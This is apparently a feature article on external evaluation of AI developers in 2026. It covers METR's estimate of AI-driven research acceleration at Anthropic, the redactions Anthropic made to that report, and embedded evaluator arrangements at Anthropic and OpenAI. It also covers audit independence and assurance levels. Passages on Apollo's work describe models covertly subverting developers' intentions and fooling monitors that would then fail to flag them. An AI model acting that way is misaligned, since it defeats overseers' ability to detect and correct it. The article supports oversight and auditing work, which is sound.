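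METR gives other reasons for caution in its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models were in practice. METR settled on a factor of about 2 for well-defined tasks, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

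METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR based this estimate partly on its confidence that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI having doubled the pace, although METR gave little weight to the informal Slack polls.

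But several other causes remain possible. The index would also have risen if Anthropic's researchers had thought of a better training method without AI's help. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and says one of the main weaknesses of its analysis is that it may have underrated them. Records of who made which advance could help to separate the causes, but METR's readers cannot see them.

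The conclusion is more believable because METR did not expect it. Its team had thought a marked acceleration was unlikely, because research usually gets harder as it advances and depends heavily on computing power. An evaluator who had predicted a doubling might have found one and stopped looking for problems. The staff on the project still disagreed, and METR attributes the estimate to most of them.

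METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of these obstacles had changed several times as more detailed information arrived, and might have changed again with another month of access.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material.

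Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the deletions hard to describe without revealing their content. According to thezvi, the missing parts included the analysis of possible obstacles to further progress.

Besides the commercial reasons for the redactions, McCandlish gave a safety reason. He argued that if the details helped competitors go faster, they would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic thought it had made the right choice but was still weighing it.

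Readers cannot tell whether these reasons apply to every deletion, because they cannot see what Anthropic deleted, but someone else could check for them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted version and give the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for getting the report. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

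METR acknowledged that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it all together. Because readers can't compare this evidence with evidence from elsewhere or reach their own conclusions about it, they have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal for such important questions. KSL reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

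Readers lose the most from hidden evidence when they would interpret it differently from METR. Suppose the published evidence is twice as likely if AI caused most of the acceleration as if it did not, and METR considers the hidden evidence five times as likely. Starting from even odds, METR would put the probability that AI caused most of the acceleration at 91%. A sceptic who started from the same odds and saw the hidden evidence might consider it only 1.2 times as likely, and would reach 71%. Without seeing it, the sceptic can only guess how much to move towards METR's estimate.

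The deletions probably did not change METR's headline. METR was free to say that its findings depended on missing evidence, and it did. It is also unclear which headline Anthropic would have preferred, since its share listing was two weeks away while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

### Evaluators with desks

On 15 October, while the assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company computers and a place to work. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team.

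Such access lets the evaluators decide where to look. METR's acceleration team had to request data, so it could ask only for documents it knew or guessed existed. An employee can search the company's files for "monitor disabled" and see what comes up.

The terms of publication have also improved. When METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. In the acceleration assessment, it could remove anything that was not already public. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic cannot veto publication by the six embedded staff, and Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) says they can publish anything except sensitive information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stresses that the company can still require METR to leave out some findings. The effect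 of this restriction depends on what Anthropic counts as sensitive. The most informative evidence in the acceleration assessment was mostly the kind Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors.

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise as well as independence, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly told TechCrunch that access needs to come with skilled evaluators and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face was in early talks to become an evaluator at Anthropic, so she had a stake in the subject. No single organisation is likely to have all the skills needed, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

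OpenAI took a different approach. In September Sam Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces many of the terms. Each assessor gets what its evaluation requires from "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which include source code, training data, monitoring systems, and versions of models saved during training.

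Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable and that others criticised the limits on access. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when it announced the agreements. It presents them as fulfilling its promise in the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz considers this plausible because signatories promised only to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Altman's pledge went further than the accord. An OpenAI employee can look into something outside their own project, but an assessor whose access is tailored to one evaluation may not be able to. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still keep the pledge.

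Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did attempt it, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

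For its first stage, Apollo will see selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and behaviour that the monitors have flagged. Flagged behaviour is poor evidence for the third claim unless the fourth is true, because the monitors would not flag a model that fooled them. Apollo will also have the computing power to run its own tests, so it won't have to rely on the flags alone.

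In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR looks for what the monitors missed. The assessment covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample records of what the model did. If its staff read 3,000 records chosen at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one record in 1,000 is bad. For any large sample with no bad cases, this limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. A run with ten million records could still contain almost 10,000 bad ones. If METR's staff recognise only half of the bad records they read, the limit doubles.

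Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is closer to a consultant than an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might make another offer, and Goodfire would have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

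### What employees tell the assessors

Apollo has agreed, unusually, not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

If an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks, Apollo can check the monitoring records and publish any gap it finds. If it finds none, it can ask OpenAI to confirm what she said. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn that the company would not confirm something, but not that the claim was about a monitor.

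The rule has some merit, because an engineer can be mistaken or may be repeating a rumour, and a log is better evidence than her memory. Apollo can still use her remark to decide which logs to read. An attestation is also better evidence than an anonymous quotation in one respect, because the company has put its name to it and could face penalties if it is false.

Apollo could publish a statement from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other evidence for it. This rule is most damaging when there is no record. If a manager told a team not to investigate a strange result and nobody wrote it down, the team's word may be the only evidence, and OpenAI would have little reason to confirm it. METR worked under no such rule at Anthropic, and it reported staff as saying that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, not by working alone.

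A reported refusal can still be informative. Suppose OpenAI refuses to attest to 70% of statements that are true and damaging, and to 20% of all other statements, because those it refuses are wrong or reveal trade secrets. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5, and raises the probability that a statement was true and damaging from 20% to 47%. If OpenAI had a policy of refusing 70% of all requests regardless of content, a refusal would leave that probability at 20%. Readers could interpret refusals better if Apollo could publish how many attestations it asked for and how many it received.

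Employees also have to be willing to talk. To request an attestation, Apollo must tell OpenAI what it has heard, and the company may be able to work out who said it. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October says the company told him it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. Staff who believe him may tell an assessor only what they would be happy for their managers to hear.

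### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment in Gujarat, India, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required many factories to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee. Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. The new system had four main features:

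- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent teams repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

The researchers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system to check those auditors' reports. The auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They found that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air), when about 59% actually did.

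Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to the new system using more honest firms. In response, the factories cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

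The regulator could learn almost nothing about particulates from the old audits. Of every 100 factories, 41 complied and 59 did not. If every violation that the auditors reported was real, they passed all 41 that complied and 52 of the 59 that did not. A compliant factory was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to get a clean report as a non-compliant one, and a clean report raised the probability of compliance from 41% to 44%. If the new system cut false passes for particulates by the same 80%, that ratio would rise to about 5.7, and a clean report would raise the probability to 80%.

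AI evaluators resemble the old auditors in that the companies choose them and can decline to invite them back. Unlike those auditors, METR is funded by donations rather than fees, though it discloses that it uses free tokens from AI companies for its own research. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that test, but it is less clear whether it meets the operational part, because an organisation that studies the newest models would find its work much harder if developers stopped supplying them.

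METR's record suggests that it does not soften its findings to keep its access. In May, METR published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far more data than before. METR then published its criticism of the August risk report on the same day as the acceleration assessment. This record is better evidence of independence than a promise, but it comes from one evaluator and one company, and a company that tired of criticism could quietly choose a gentler evaluator next time.

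Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose requiring disclosure of financial ties, imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies, and looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

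The Gujarat experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show whether changing the source of payment alone would have been enough. For AI evaluators, the repeated measurements may be the most useful part to copy. A second team could receive the data that METR saw at Anthropic and calculate the acceleration without knowing METR's answer. The comparison would be valuable even if nobody doubted METR's honesty, because reasonable choices of method had already produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

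### AI Assurance Levels

Evaluations that differ this much in access and independence should not all carry the same weight. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels, published in January 2026, to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Some of them worked at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain influence if audits become standard.

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company. They take still less for granted at level 3, and at level 4 they can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

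The proposal predates the 2026 arrangements with embedded evaluators, so placing them on its scale requires judgement. METR's acceleration assessment falls between levels 1 and 2. It used much non-public information, but METR took the test scores from Anthropic and examined only one question rather than the company's overall risks.

The embedded team at Anthropic has the best claim to level 2, since its members can look for evidence themselves and have nearly the same access as the company's own risk staff. It would fall short if Anthropic kept the team away from important decisions or removed most of its evidence. OpenAI's agreements look closer to level 1, because each covers a limited set of questions and provides access suited to them. Together, the four assessors will see more of OpenAI than any one of them will, but none is responsible for assessing the whole company.

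None of these arrangements comes near level 4. To rule out serious deception, an auditor would have to know that the models and logs it saw were genuine and that the company had no others. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of Anthropic's unreleased models under different codenames from the ones staff use. This makes it harder to match the models with those mentioned in other documents or by other people.

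An auditor could look for a hidden model by accounting for all of a company's computing power. If the company's chips could have performed 100 units of work in a quarter, and genuine records of training, experiments and customer use add up to 97, a hidden model can have used at most 3. The auditor would need its own count of the chips and a way to detect padded records. Brundage and colleagues recommend paying for research and trials to make levels 3 and 4 feasible.

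Even a thorough audit can quickly go out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. METR's estimate applies explicitly to October 2026. By then Anthropic had completed three unreleased models in about four months, so anyone who quotes the estimate in the spring of 2027 will probably be describing a company that already works with newer models.
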